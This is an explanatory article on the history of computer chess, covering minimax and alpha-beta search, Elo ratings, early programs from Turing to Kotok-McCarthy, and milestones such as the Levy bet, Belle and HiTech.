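# Computer chess from novice play to far beyond the world champions

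## How does a computer play chess, and how is strength rated?

Computer chess is the field that builds and studies chess-playing programs, called engines. The first programs able to play a complete game appeared in the late 1950s and played about as well as a human beginner. In 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and by about 2006 engines on ordinary desktop computers were clearly stronger than any person. Few other skills have so long a record of machines improving from novice level to well past the best humans. Because chess players have numerical ratings, much of that record is numerical, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of how an engine picks its moves and what a rating measures.

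### The tree of moves

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information. In one of the field's first papers, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, pointed out that every position must therefore be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards, but in practice there are too many lines to follow. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

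An engine looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how the game would go from there. The positions it can reach form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, or node, from which the opponent's replies branch. Programmers count depth in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a search ten plies deep looks five moves ahead for each player.

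At the tips of the tree the engine applies an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a number without searching further. Shannon's sample function begins with material: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, White's total minus Black's. It subtracts half a point for each weak White pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), adds half a point for each weak Black one, and adds a tenth of a point for every legal move that White has in excess of Black. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else on the board. Shannon described the weights for pawns and mobility as rough guesses. The piece values have lasted surprisingly well. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual base values in engines as 300 to 350 hundredths of a pawn for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments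 for such things as the safety of the king. (Most current engines use a neural network for the job instead.)

The engine now has a number for each position at the tips of the tree and must choose one move at the root. It does this with minimax, which assumes that White always picks the branch with the highest number and Black the one with the lowest. Shannon illustrated minimax with a tree of three White moves and three Black replies to each, in which Black's best replies left White with +1, −7 and −6. The table below keeps those three results and uses invented numbers for the other six positions.

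| White's move | Black's 1st reply | Black's 2nd reply | Black's 3rd reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | 0 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +2 | +3 | −6 |

White plays move A because it guarantees at least +1. Move B could lead to the +8 in the second row of the table, the best score for White, but Black chooses the reply and will take the −7. In a deeper tree, the engine works back from the tips to the root one ply at a time, taking the lowest score where Black moves and the highest where White moves.

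### Cutting the tree down

Searching deeply is difficult because the number of tips grows so quickly. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, uses an average of about 35 legal moves per position, a little above Shannon's figure. At that rate, each extra ply multiplies the tips by 35, so two plies give 1,225 positions, four give 1.5 million and six give 1.8 billion. A computer 35 times as fast can search only one ply deeper in the same time. Shannon calculated that searching three moves by each side would take more than 16 minutes for each move, even at one position per microsecond, a speed he thought very optimistic.

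Much of that work is unnecessary. The engine can read the table from left to right, one row at a time. The first row shows that move A secures +1. In the second row, Black's first reply to move B scores −7. This makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, so the engine skips them without evaluating the +8 or the 0. It rejects move C after the first reply for the same reason. The engine therefore chooses the same move as plain minimax after evaluating five positions instead of nine.

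This is called alpha-beta pruning, and each early stop is called a cutoff. The name comes from two bounds that the engine keeps as it searches the tree. Alpha is the score that the side to move is already guaranteed, and beta is the score above which the opponent would choose a different move earlier. A branch that falls outside these bounds cannot affect the choice of move at the root. According to Marsland, the idea had appeared in print by 1958, and Alexander Brudno seems to have given it its first thorough treatment in 1963.

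How much the method saves depends on the order in which the engine takes the moves. Read the same table backwards, from the bottom right corner to the top left, and it saves nothing, since the weak moves come first and each refutation comes last. In the best case the engine happens to try the best move first at every node. For that case the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that a tree with W moves per position and a depth of D plies still requires

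W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

positions at the tips, where the brackets round D/2 up and down to a whole number. With three moves and two plies this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the table. With 35 moves and six plies it gives 85,749, against 1.8 billion without pruning.

The exponent is halved because the engine has to check every reply to show that a move is good, but needs only one strong reply to show that a move is bad. In a perfectly ordered search, plies at which the engine must try every move alternate with plies at which one move is enough, so only half of the plies multiply the work. The total grows like 35^(D/2), or about 5.9^D, since the square root of 35 is about 5.9. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about six on average, instead of 35, and the same amount of computation reaches nearly twice as deep.

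An engine cannot know the best move before it searches, but a decent guess lets it prune much more of the tree. Engines therefore try captures early, along with moves that caused cutoffs elsewhere in the tree. They also search first to one ply, then two, then three, using each search to order the moves for the next. In Marsland's tests on a set of standard positions, a combination of such aids came close to the theoretical minimum at odd depths. Regan also says that engines can often approach the best case, but that good cutoffs alone reduce the growth per ply only to about a factor of six, so the tree still grows exponentially with depth.

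Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so an engine also saves work by storing the positions it has searched in a large block of memory called a transposition table. Each entry records the position's score, the best move and the depth of the search. When the position comes up again, the engine can reuse the result if the earlier search went deep enough. If not, it still has a good move to try first.

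### Where to stop, and which moves to skip

An evaluation function that counts material gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count shows White a queen ahead. Shannon saw this problem and wanted to evaluate only "relatively quiescent positions". Engines do this with a quiescence search. At the nominal end of the tree, they continue searching captures, and sometimes checks and pawn promotions, until the position settles before counting material.

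The cure only partly works. Marsland reproduces a position in which Black cannot save the queen from an attack along a diagonal but can delay its loss by pushing pawns, one after another, into the White bishop's path. Each push loses a pawn and delays the loss of the queen by two plies, so a search eight plies deep may still score the line as four pawns lost and the queen saved. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and in 1986 Marsland considered it an unresolved defect of every chess program.

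Shannon also asked whether a machine should look at every move. He called a program that examines all variations to a fixed depth Type A, and this approach is now usually called full-width search. He expected such a program to be slow and weak, and he compared it with a human master. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and one of them considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. A Type A machine looking three moves ahead for each side would go through about a billion.

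Shannon's alternative, Type B, follows forcing lines until they reach a quiet position. It screens the moves along the way, giving priority to checks, captures and attacks and becoming stricter as the line gets longer. Its descendants are called selective search. Shannon himself warned that a move that appears to give a piece away is often very strong, and a program that discards such a move at the first ply never examines the continuation that makes it strong. Thirty-six years later, Marsland called this kind of pruning error-prone and recommended avoiding most of the methods then in use. Alpha-beta avoids this risk because it drops only moves that it has proved irrelevant at the chosen depth.

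Alpha-beta, which Shannon did not have, overturned his verdict on Type A. Brute-force search became very successful from the 1970s onwards, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*. Programs could also combine the two types. Marsland's model program of 1986 considers every move for the first few plies, becomes selective below that and finishes with a quiescence search.

### What an Elo rating measures

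Depth and speed describe an engine's workings. Its strength shows only in results, and chess already had a way to put results on a scale. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, and FIDE, the international federation, later adopted it. It attaches a number to each player such that the difference between two numbers predicts the score between them. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

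E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings (d = 0) each have an expected score of one half. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent (d = 200) has an expected score of E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 1/1.316, or about 76%. Over a hundred games, this could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, because the formula gives only the expected total, not the mix of wins, draws and losses.

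*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports a gap of 665 points between the engine Stockfish 13's rating of 3,547 in July 2021 and the highest human rating ever, 2,882. For d = 665, E is about 98%. That figure holds only if both ratings are on the same scale, which is doubtful because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

A second reason for care with large gaps, which applies to humans as well, is that favourites score less than FIDE's table predicts. FIDE reads expected scores from this table instead of calculating them with the formula, which FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes as a close approximation. The table in the current regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives 76% for a gap of 200, in agreement with the formula, but 99% for a gap of 665 and 100% for any gap above 735. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point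 rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a count by the statistician Jeff Sonas of 199 games in which players rated between 2,600 and 2,799 met opponents rated below 2,000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, but the table gives 98% even for the smallest possible gap in that sample, about 600 points. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is worth about 100 rating points, because the curve is so flat at this end that small differences in score correspond to large differences in rating.

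Ratings move after games by a simple correction:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A player rated 1,800 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2,000. FIDE sets K at 20 for most players below 2,400, so a win adds 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points to the lower-rated player's rating, a draw adds 5.2 and a loss subtracts 4.8. An underrated player keeps scoring above expectation and climbs until the gains and losses balance. A larger K speeds this up, so newcomers have a K of 40 to help them reach their level quickly. Players who have reached 2,400 have a K of 10, and FIDE estimates that new results then take about 75 games to largely replace old ones in a rating.

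### The human range

The higher ratings on the scale have fairly firm meanings. According to Regan, chess players informally call someone a master at 2,200, the international master title requires 2,400, and the grandmaster title requires 2,500. Kasparov, the first player to pass 2,800, peaked at 2,851. Guinness World Records' *Highest Chess Rating, Men* lists the record as 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen of Norway reached in May 2014 and again in August 2019.

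The bottom of the human range is much less well defined than the top. AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence on AI progress, starts the range at around 800 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner at around 1,000 and a strong club player at 1,800. FIDE publishes no ratings below 1,400, so its ratings can't show where the range begins. The last column of the table applies the formula to each landmark.

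| Level | Elo rating | Expected score against a 2,200 master |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | about 800 | 0.03% |
| Strong club player | 1,800 | 9% |
| Master | 2,200 | 50% |
| International master | 2,400 | 76% |
| Grandmaster | 2,500 | 85% |
| Highest human rating | 2,882 | 98% |

The 0.03% is inferred from a chain of results, not measured from thousands of games between beginners and masters. Beginners play slightly better players, who play better ones, and so on up to Carlsen. Ratings are comparable only within a rating pool, a group whose members mostly play one another. The same rating can represent quite different strengths in two pools whose members never play each other.

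FIDE's regulations describe the scale as arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the world would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Anywhere on the scale, each additional 200 rating points multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by about 3.2, and each additional 400 multiplies it by 10. So a player rated 1,000 should score 76% against one rated 800, as should a player rated 2,800 against one rated 2,600. But equal rating gaps don't necessarily reflect equal gaps in knowledge. A beginner may go from 800 to 1,000 in a few weeks by no longer leaving pieces where the opponent can take them for nothing, while most grandmasters never get from 2,600 to 2,800. When an engine's rating rises in a straight line over the years, its expected ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent grows by a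 constant factor each year. Elo doesn't measure how much better the engine's chess has become in any other sense.

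## How well did the first chess programs play?

Programmers in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first chess programs between 1950 and 1966. None of the programs had a rating. Charts of computer chess usually begin at about 800 Elo in the late 1950s, but that figure is an estimate, and only a few games survive to test it against.

| Program | Machine | Search | Time per move | Games |
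|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's Turochamp, 1952 | None (Turing worked by hand) | 2 plies | 15 minutes to over half an hour | One win, one loss |
| Los Alamos program, 1956 | MANIAC I | 4 plies, every move, 6-by-6 board | About 12 minutes | One against itself, one win, one loss |
| Bernstein's program, 1957 | IBM 704 | 4 plies, 7 moves per position | About 8 minutes | A few against people |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, late 1950s | JOHNNIAC | Selective, depth varied | Over an hour | None against a rated player |
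| Kotok-McCarthy, 1962 | IBM 7090 | Selective, with alpha-beta | 5 to 20 minutes | Parts of four games, then a 1–3 match loss |
| ITEP program, 1966–67 | M-2 | Full-width, 3 plies, later 5 | Nine months for four games | A 3–1 match win |

### Turing's rules and the small board at Los Alamos

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote rules for choosing a chess move before any machine could run them. In 1952 he worked through them with paper and pencil, taking more than half an hour for each move, according to History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper*. He beat a beginner, the wife of his colleague David Champernowne, and lost to Alick Glennie, a computer scientist. ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* prints all 29 moves of the loss to Glennie, so Thompson and colleagues are wrong to write that Turing's method could not play a full game.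 At half an hour a move, Turing's side of that game comes to more than 14 hours of arithmetic. A computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds a move. Turing began to program the rules on a Ferranti Mark 1 computer at Manchester but died before he had finished.

White, which followed Turing's rules, pushed both rook's pawns on moves 7 and 8 for no obvious reason. Glennie, playing Black, let White get two pawns ahead by move 12 but had won both back by move 21. On move 29, with material level, White's queen captured a pawn on the same file as its own king. Glennie put a rook on that file, and the queen could not leave it without exposing the king. White was about to lose its queen for a rook, so Turing resigned.

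A short search makes this kind of mistake. Turing's rules looked two plies ahead, which covers White's capture and Black's rook move. White is then a pawn up, but Black takes the queen two plies later. According to Michael Brudno's essay *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, Turing judged in his 1953 text that the best chess algorithm of the time played "aimless" chess.

Programmers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico made full-width search feasible on a slow machine by shrinking the game to a six-by-six board without bishops. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988; reprint of a 1958 paper) describes the method. The program looked two moves ahead for each side, scored the final positions by material and mobility, and chose its move by minimax.

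The program played one game against itself. It then lost to a strong player who had started without a queen, and beat a laboratory assistant who had learned the rules a week earlier. That win was the first time a computer beat a person at a chess-like game. The result is little help in estimating an Elo rating, because ratings are based on full chess, which the program could not play.

### Full chess on large computers

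Alex Bernstein and three colleagues at IBM wrote what historians generally count as the first complete chess program, in about 1957. It was a Shannon Type B program, which used a set of rules to pick seven plausible moves at each position and searched only those, to a depth of four plies. It examined 2,800 positions in about eight minutes, or roughly six a second. At that speed, a full-width search to four plies, with Shannon's 30 moves per position, would have taken more than a day and a half for each move.

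Bernstein's program did not use alpha-beta pruning, which could have cut the 2,401 positions at the tips of its search tree to as few as 97. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, later remarked that Turing, Shannon, the Los Alamos group and Bernstein had all missed the idea, although human players use it (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*).

How well the program played is uncertain. *History of Information* reports that it could defeat an inexperienced opponent, without naming an opponent or giving a score. According to other histories, even a beginner could beat the programs of the period. Bernstein and his co-author Michael de V. Roberts ended their 1958 *Scientific American* article by claiming only "some glimmerings of ideas" about how to stop a machine repeating its mistakes. Someone who had beaten the program could presumably do so again with the same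 moves.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wanted a program that chose moves the way strong human players do. They wrote it in a high-level language, which was convenient for them but made the program slow. The computer scientist L. Stephen Coles writes in the Dr. Dobb's article *Computer Chess* that it took more than an hour to choose a move. At that speed, it would have needed more than 40 hours to play a 40-move game.

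Alan Kotok and other students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on Kotok-McCarthy between 1959 and 1962, using whatever computer time they could find. They started from Bernstein's approach and added alpha-beta at McCarthy's suggestion. When they graduated, the program had played parts of four games. Kotok judged it comparable to an amateur with about 100 games' experience. This is the most specific estimate of strength that any of these programmers left, but Kotok was judging his own program from four unfinished games.

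The program played its only match after McCarthy visited the Soviet Union in 1965 and a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow challenged him. It was the first match between two chess programs, and the two sides sent their moves by telegraph over nine months in 1966 and 1967. The Soviet program, which searched every move, drew two games with a weak version that looked three plies ahead, then won two with a version that looked five.

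The match was a poor test of Type A against Type B, although many people took the result as a victory for Type A. Nobody had developed Kotok-McCarthy since 1962, and by 1965 programmers at MIT already knew some of its faults and were correcting them in a successor.

### A champion within ten years

When programs played at this level, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years if the rules let it compete. AGIRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI, traces the forecast to their 1958 paper in the journal *Operations Research*. The paper began as a talk that Simon gave in November 1957, which explains why Atari Archives' *A Brief History* and the Chess Programming Wiki date the forecast to 1957. The former attributes it to Newell and the latter to Simon. Coles quotes a stronger version, that the computer would "routinely beat" the best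 player in the world, but that is not the printed wording.

The forecast was about 30 years too early. To rise from a rating of 800 to a champion's rating of about 2,700 in ten years, programs would have had to gain 190 points a year. Coles later measured their actual gain at about 40 points a year. The Carnegie group had recently found a form of alpha-beta, which may have encouraged them, but they did not foresee how hard it would be to order the moves well, as the method requires.

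In the 1960s, Coles asked Simon about the forecast. Simon seemed embarrassed to have his name on it but would not withdraw it. He said he had assumed that many more AI researchers would work on chess, and he still thought ten years' worth of effort would be enough. He may have been right, but nobody had counted the effort. The famous sentence in his and Newell's forecast gave a number of years without stating the assumption about researchers.

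### Where the figure of 800 comes from

In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) charted computer chess ratings rising from "800 (infant)" in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. AI Impacts reads the first point as 1957 and plausibly identifies it with Bernstein's program. Moravec does not appear to give a source for that point.

Coles's chart starts earlier and higher, with a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, again without a source. AI Impacts dates his article to 2002, but Coles writes as if it were about 1993 and Deep Blue were still being built. He fitted a straight line rising 800 points in 20 years, or 40 points a year, and extended it to meet the best humans at about 2,820 in 1997. Extended backwards, the line gives 940 in 1950 and 1,220 in 1957. The chart's 1950 value cannot be a measurement, because no computer could play chess then. Shannon had just published his proposal, and Turing's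 two games by hand were two years away. The early part of the chart may just be the line extended backwards.

Thompson and colleagues also begin with Bernstein's program, whose rating they describe as novice. This may not be independent support, since Moravec's book is one of their data sources. "Novice" also doesn't have to mean 800. They report an average gain of 37.6 points a year, and counting back at that rate from a rating of 3,547 in 2021 gives about 1,140 in 1957.

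Games against rated players would show how well the early programs played, but the programs were too slow for them. A tournament player might have two hours for 40 moves, and Bernstein's program would have needed more than five. Computer time was also scarce, and ratings were new. Coles, writing in about 1993, said that the practice of rating every tournament player was about 40 years old. In 1967, ten years after Bernstein's program, MIT's Mac Hack VI became the first program to enter human tournaments and the first to receive a rating, according to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com.

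### Testing 800 against the games

The surviving results establish little about how well Turing's rules played. Under the Elo formula, a player has an expected score of only 5% against someone about 510 points stronger. If Champernowne's wife played at 800, Turing's win over her makes it unlikely that his rules played below about 290. His loss to Glennie makes it unlikely that they played more than about 510 points above Glennie, whose strength nobody recorded. If Glennie was a casual player of about 1,400, the two games are consistent with any rating from about 290 to 1,900.

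The telegraph match can't show where either program stood on the human scale, because neither ever played in a pool with rated humans. Its 3–1 score corresponds to a gap of about 190 rating points, which is a very rough estimate of the difference in strength between the two programs.

The moves are more informative. In the first 28 moves against Glennie, White lost pawns but never left a piece where Black could take it for nothing. Complete beginners constantly make that mistake, and even a two-ply search prevents most instances of it. White then lost its queen to a threat that many people learn to see in their first months of play. This game, the win at Los Alamos over a player who had learned chess a week earlier, and Kotok's comparison with an amateur who had played 100 games suggest that the first programs played at the lower end of the human range. In the mid-1960s, the philosopher Hubert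 Dreyfus asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old child.

So 800 is a reasonable rating for 1957, give or take several hundred points. AI Impacts also uses 800 as the bottom of the human range, which makes the start of the climb look tidier than it was. If Bernstein's program played at 800, machines entered the human range as soon as they could play a whole game. If it played at 1,000, they started about a tenth of the way from the bottom of the range to Kasparov's peak of 2,851. If it played at 500, they were still below the range in 1957 and, at Coles's 40 points a year, would have reached it in about 1964.

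AI Impacts chose Moravec's figure over Coles's partly because it implies a later start, which avoids exaggerating how long machines took to cross the human range. It concludes that machines entered the range "in 1957 at the latest". That would still be true if Coles's higher figure were right, but not if the true rating was below 800. The evidence better supports its more cautious conclusion that machines did not spend decades between first playing chess and playing like a beginner. Even with the low figure of 500, the gap is about seven years, and by 1967 Mac Hack VI was playing rated opponents in tournaments.

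## When did programs first beat masters and grandmasters?

A program first beat a master in a slow game in 1978 and a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Histories of computer chess give other dates, some ten years apart. The dates may differ because some refer to a single win and others to a win at blitz (in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game), a tournament result or a rating earned over many games. Programs reached these milestones at very different times.

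The table lists the main results from 1967 to 1989, with the program's score first. "Slow" means tournament conditions, typically about two hours for each player's first 40 moves. The usual chronologies omit the time limits for the 1980s matches. Ratings are on the US Chess Federation's scale unless marked FIDE.

| Date | Program | Event | Score | Opponents' ratings | Time control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
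| January 1967 | Mac Hack VI | Club tournament, Boston | ½–4½ | 2,190 in the first game | Slow |
| Spring 1967 | Mac Hack VI | Game with Ben Landey, Boston | 1–0 | 1,510 | Slow |
| July 1976 | Chess 4.5 | Paul Masson, Class B | 5–0 | 1,600–1,799 | Slow |
| February 1977 | Chess 4.5 or 4.6 | Minnesota Open | First place | 1,969 and 2,016 among them | Slow |
| August–September 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Match with David Levy | 1½–3½ | About 2,510 | 40 moves in two hours |
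| 1981 | Cray Blitz | Mississippi championship | 5–0 | 2,262 in round four | Slow |
| August 1982 | Four programs | Match with four experts | 6–10 | 1,995–2,097 | Not given |
| 1983 | Belle | US Open | 8½–3½ | Mixed field | Slow |
| April 1984 | Cray Blitz | Match with Levy | 0–4 | Retired since 1978 | Not given |
| July 1988 | HiTech | Pennsylvania championship | 4½–½ | Up to 2,485 | Slow |
| September 1988 | HiTech | Match with Arnold Denker | 3½–½ | 2,300 (FIDE) | Not given |
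| November 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach | 6½–1½ | Several grandmasters | Slow |
| October 1989 | Deep Thought | Match with Garry Kasparov | 0–2 | 2,775 (FIDE) | Not given |
| December 1989 | Deep Thought | Match with Levy | 4–0 | Retired since 1978 | Not given |

### Mac Hack VI joins a chess club

Richard Greenblatt wrote Mac Hack VI at MIT for a PDP-6 computer, on which it examined about ten positions a second. It played its first tournament game on 21 January 1967, according to a newspaper report summarised in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Template:Robert Q*. Carl Wagner, rated 2,190, beat the program from Boston, with an operator sending his moves to MIT by teletype. The program drew one of its five games and lost four. A report from the time, reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017), credits it with a couple of pretty combinations but calls its play "extremely erratic" and its endgames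 very weak.

Mac Hack scored only half a point in those five games, which gave it a provisional rating of 1,239. That is still much better evidence than the rating of 800 that historians assign to 1957, because the program earned it against rated human players.

The first win came that spring. *MacHack Attack* places it at the Boston Amateur championship, against a player rated 1,510, and the game database *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* lists a 21-move win there over Ben Landey. The loser was almost certainly Landey, because Dondis (1969), in the Boston Globe column *MacHack's Victim in Revenge*, calls him the first player to lose to a computer. Dondis says Landey became famous for the loss "last year", which would be 1968, but he may have meant when Landey became famous rather than when the game was played. Landey was only the first to lose in a tournament, since the laboratory assistant at Los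 Alamos had lost to a computer on a small board in 1956.

Mac Hack also won a trophy for the best score in Class D, which covers ratings from 1,200 to 1,399. Its low rating helped it win, because its poor result in January still counted and placed it against players well below the 1,510 player it had been able to beat. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called Mac Hack the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game.

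Greenblatt later wrote, as quoted by ChessBase, that the program played in about half a dozen tournaments, beat a player rated 1,720 and drew with one rated 1,880. Its best performance rating, the rating that would predict its score in a single tournament, was 1,820. He believed that its official rating was 1,523, about 300 points lower.

### Northwestern's program wins tournaments

The strongest program of the 1970s was Chess, which Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen began at Northwestern University in Illinois in 1968. They switched to full-width search with the 4.x versions. In July 1976 Chess 4.5 won all five games in the Class B section of the Paul Masson tournament in California, becoming the first computer program to win a human tournament. The section was open only to players rated from 1,600 to 1,799, so the result showed that the program was too strong for Class B but not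 by how much. The program was rated 1,722 at the time. Its performance rating was 1,950, but that figure depends on a convention, because no finite rating gap gives an expected score of 100%.

The Minnesota Open of February 1977 was a better test. The program finished first and beat Charles Fenner, an expert rated 2,016. Accounts disagree on whether it lost a game and whether it was version 4.5 or 4.6. *Chess 4.7 versus David Levy* (Douglas, 1978) gives 4.6. The US champion, grandmaster Walter Browne, then invited the program to a simultaneous exhibition and lost to it. A grandmaster in such an exhibition plays many opponents at once and has only a moment at each board, so the win did not show that the program played at grandmaster level.

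Chess 4.7 also did better at blitz. According to Douglas, by the summer of 1978 it had a rating of 2,030 after 31 tournament games but a performance rating of 2,450 at speed chess. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 420 points above an opponent has an expected score of 92%. The difference probably arose because playing fast weakens a person more than a program. With good pruning, each extra ply takes about six times the work, so a program with a thirty-sixth of the usual time searches about two plies less. It still finds every short tactical trick, while a person in a hurry starts to miss them. Chess 4.7 had already beaten Levy at blitz before their match, and the journalist Frederic Friedel recalls in ChessBase's *Computer chess history* that in 1979 he read of a computer beating a grandmaster at blitz.

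### The Levy bet

In August 1968, the Scottish champion David Levy went to a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Their host, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet.

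McCarthy probably predicted only that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy was there, and what he wrote in Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, agrees with what he told the museum in 2005. He first lost a match to a program in 1989, so this forecast was 11 years too early. Douglas wrote instead that McCarthy and Michie had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, and Friedel repeats this. That forecast would have been 19 years too early.

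Nobody wrote down the terms of the bet. Levy would collect if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978, and the parties understood this to mean a match under tournament conditions, so he could lose a single game without losing the bet. The stake grew as other researchers joined. Seymour Papert of MIT, who at first offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years, put in £250, as did Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of COKO. In about 1974 Michie raised his share from £250 to £500, bringing the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had helped to develop.

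For most of the decade Levy had little to fear. He easily beat the Kotok program in 1968, and he writes in *Levy's Bet* (Computer History Museum) that no program before 1977 was good enough to make a formal match worth playing. In August 1977 he watched Chess 4.6 win the world computer championship and remarked, "I'd need odds the next time" (*Let's Go Big Beige Machine*, Sports Illustrated, 1977). Over the following months he played short matches against the leading American programs and the Soviet program Kaissa. According to Douglas, each match was to have two games, and Levy won the first game every time.

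By then he had a method. Creative Computing (1977) describes an evening on which he played several programs at once, leaving their stored opening moves as early as he could and keeping the positions closed, with few open lines for the pieces. He told the museum that the programs could calculate every trick a few moves deep, so he first checked that he was not walking into one. He then made quiet moves whose effects would come much later, beyond the depth of the program's search. Because the program found no threat to answer, it made aimless moves that weakened its position or took a piece away from a square it would eventually need to defend.

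The match with Chess 4.7 began in Toronto on 26 August 1978. Levy sat in a glass booth at the Canadian National Exhibition, while the program ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 in Minnesota, connected by telephone. Levy needed three points from six scheduled games to win the bet.

Levy nearly lost the first game by playing too quietly. While he spent several minutes on his 12th move, the program kept calculating and found a knight sacrifice that gave it a winning attack. He later said that he would have resigned if a human master had played it. He played on because he trusted himself to outplay the machine in the endgame, and he drew. He then won two closed games. In one, he played White but set up the Sicilian Defence, a Black opening he had used all his life, because he knew which endgame to aim for.

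Levy now led by 2½ to ½ and needed only a draw. He wanted to see how a sharp tactical game would go, so he chose the Greco Counter Gambit, a risky opening he had played a few hours earlier with a Toronto street player, Josef Smolij. The program won in 56 moves. Douglas, who had helped to connect the computer for the match, called it the first computer victory at master level in tournament play. Levy returned to closed positions in the fifth game and won the match by 3½ to 1½.

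Later accounts of this event contain errors, even though it is well documented. One history wrongly gives the score as 4½–1½, and the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a photograph, *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* (1978), gives the wrong version of the program. The moves of all five games in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* agree with Douglas's report.

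The score corresponds to a gap of about 150 rating points. Levy put his own strength at about 2,510 on the US scale (he thought the FIDE scale ran some 150 points lower), so the program performed at about 2,360, far above its tournament rating of 2,030. Without the fourth game, in which Levy decided to try a gambit, he would have scored 3½–½. That corresponds to a gap of about 340 points and puts the program's performance at only 2,170, almost 200 points lower. Levy judged the program to be at least 200 points weaker than he was.

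McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, though Levy says that Kozdrowicki never did. McCarthy told Levy that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program but progress had come from brute force.

### Two claims to the first master rating

Both Cray Blitz and Belle have a claim to be the first program to reach master level, a rating of 2,200. Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer. In 1981 it won all five games in the Mississippi championship, beat a master rated 2,262 and finished with a rating of 2,258. In August 1982 it was one of four leading programs that played four experts at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The experts' ratings averaged 2,035, and Cray Blitz scored 1½ out of 4 against them, a performance rating of about 1,950. Both events had too few games to show much about the program's strength.

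Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with custom chess hardware, did no better in Pittsburgh. It had also lost both games of a match with a Canadian master in 1981. But in 1983 it scored 8½ out of 12 at the US Open, a performance rating of 2,363, and earned a master rating. Twelve games against a large field are better evidence than a perfect score in a small state championship, so 1983 is the safer date.

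An international master who knew a program's weaknesses could still beat it after it had reached 2,200. After 1978 Levy bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match for another five years. In April 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, 4–0, although he thought one of the points might have been a forfeit after a hardware fault.

### HiTech and Deep Thought

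The next two machines came from Carnegie Mellon and used custom chess hardware. HiTech scored 5½ out of 8 against Pittsburgh's strongest masters in 1985, a performance rating of 2,443. *Hitech Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) reports that it won the Pennsylvania championship on 23 and 24 July 1988, in a field of 46 that included eight masters. The international master Ed Formanek had won his first four games and needed only a draw with HiTech in the last round to take the title, but HiTech beat him in the endgame. HiTech's rating passed 2,400, the threshold for senior master in the United States.

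In September HiTech beat Arnold Denker 3½–½ in New York, in the first match that a grandmaster lost to a program. But Denker's FIDE rating was 2,300, which is 200 points below the usual standard for the title. It was also lower than Formanek's rating, even allowing for the difference between the two scales.

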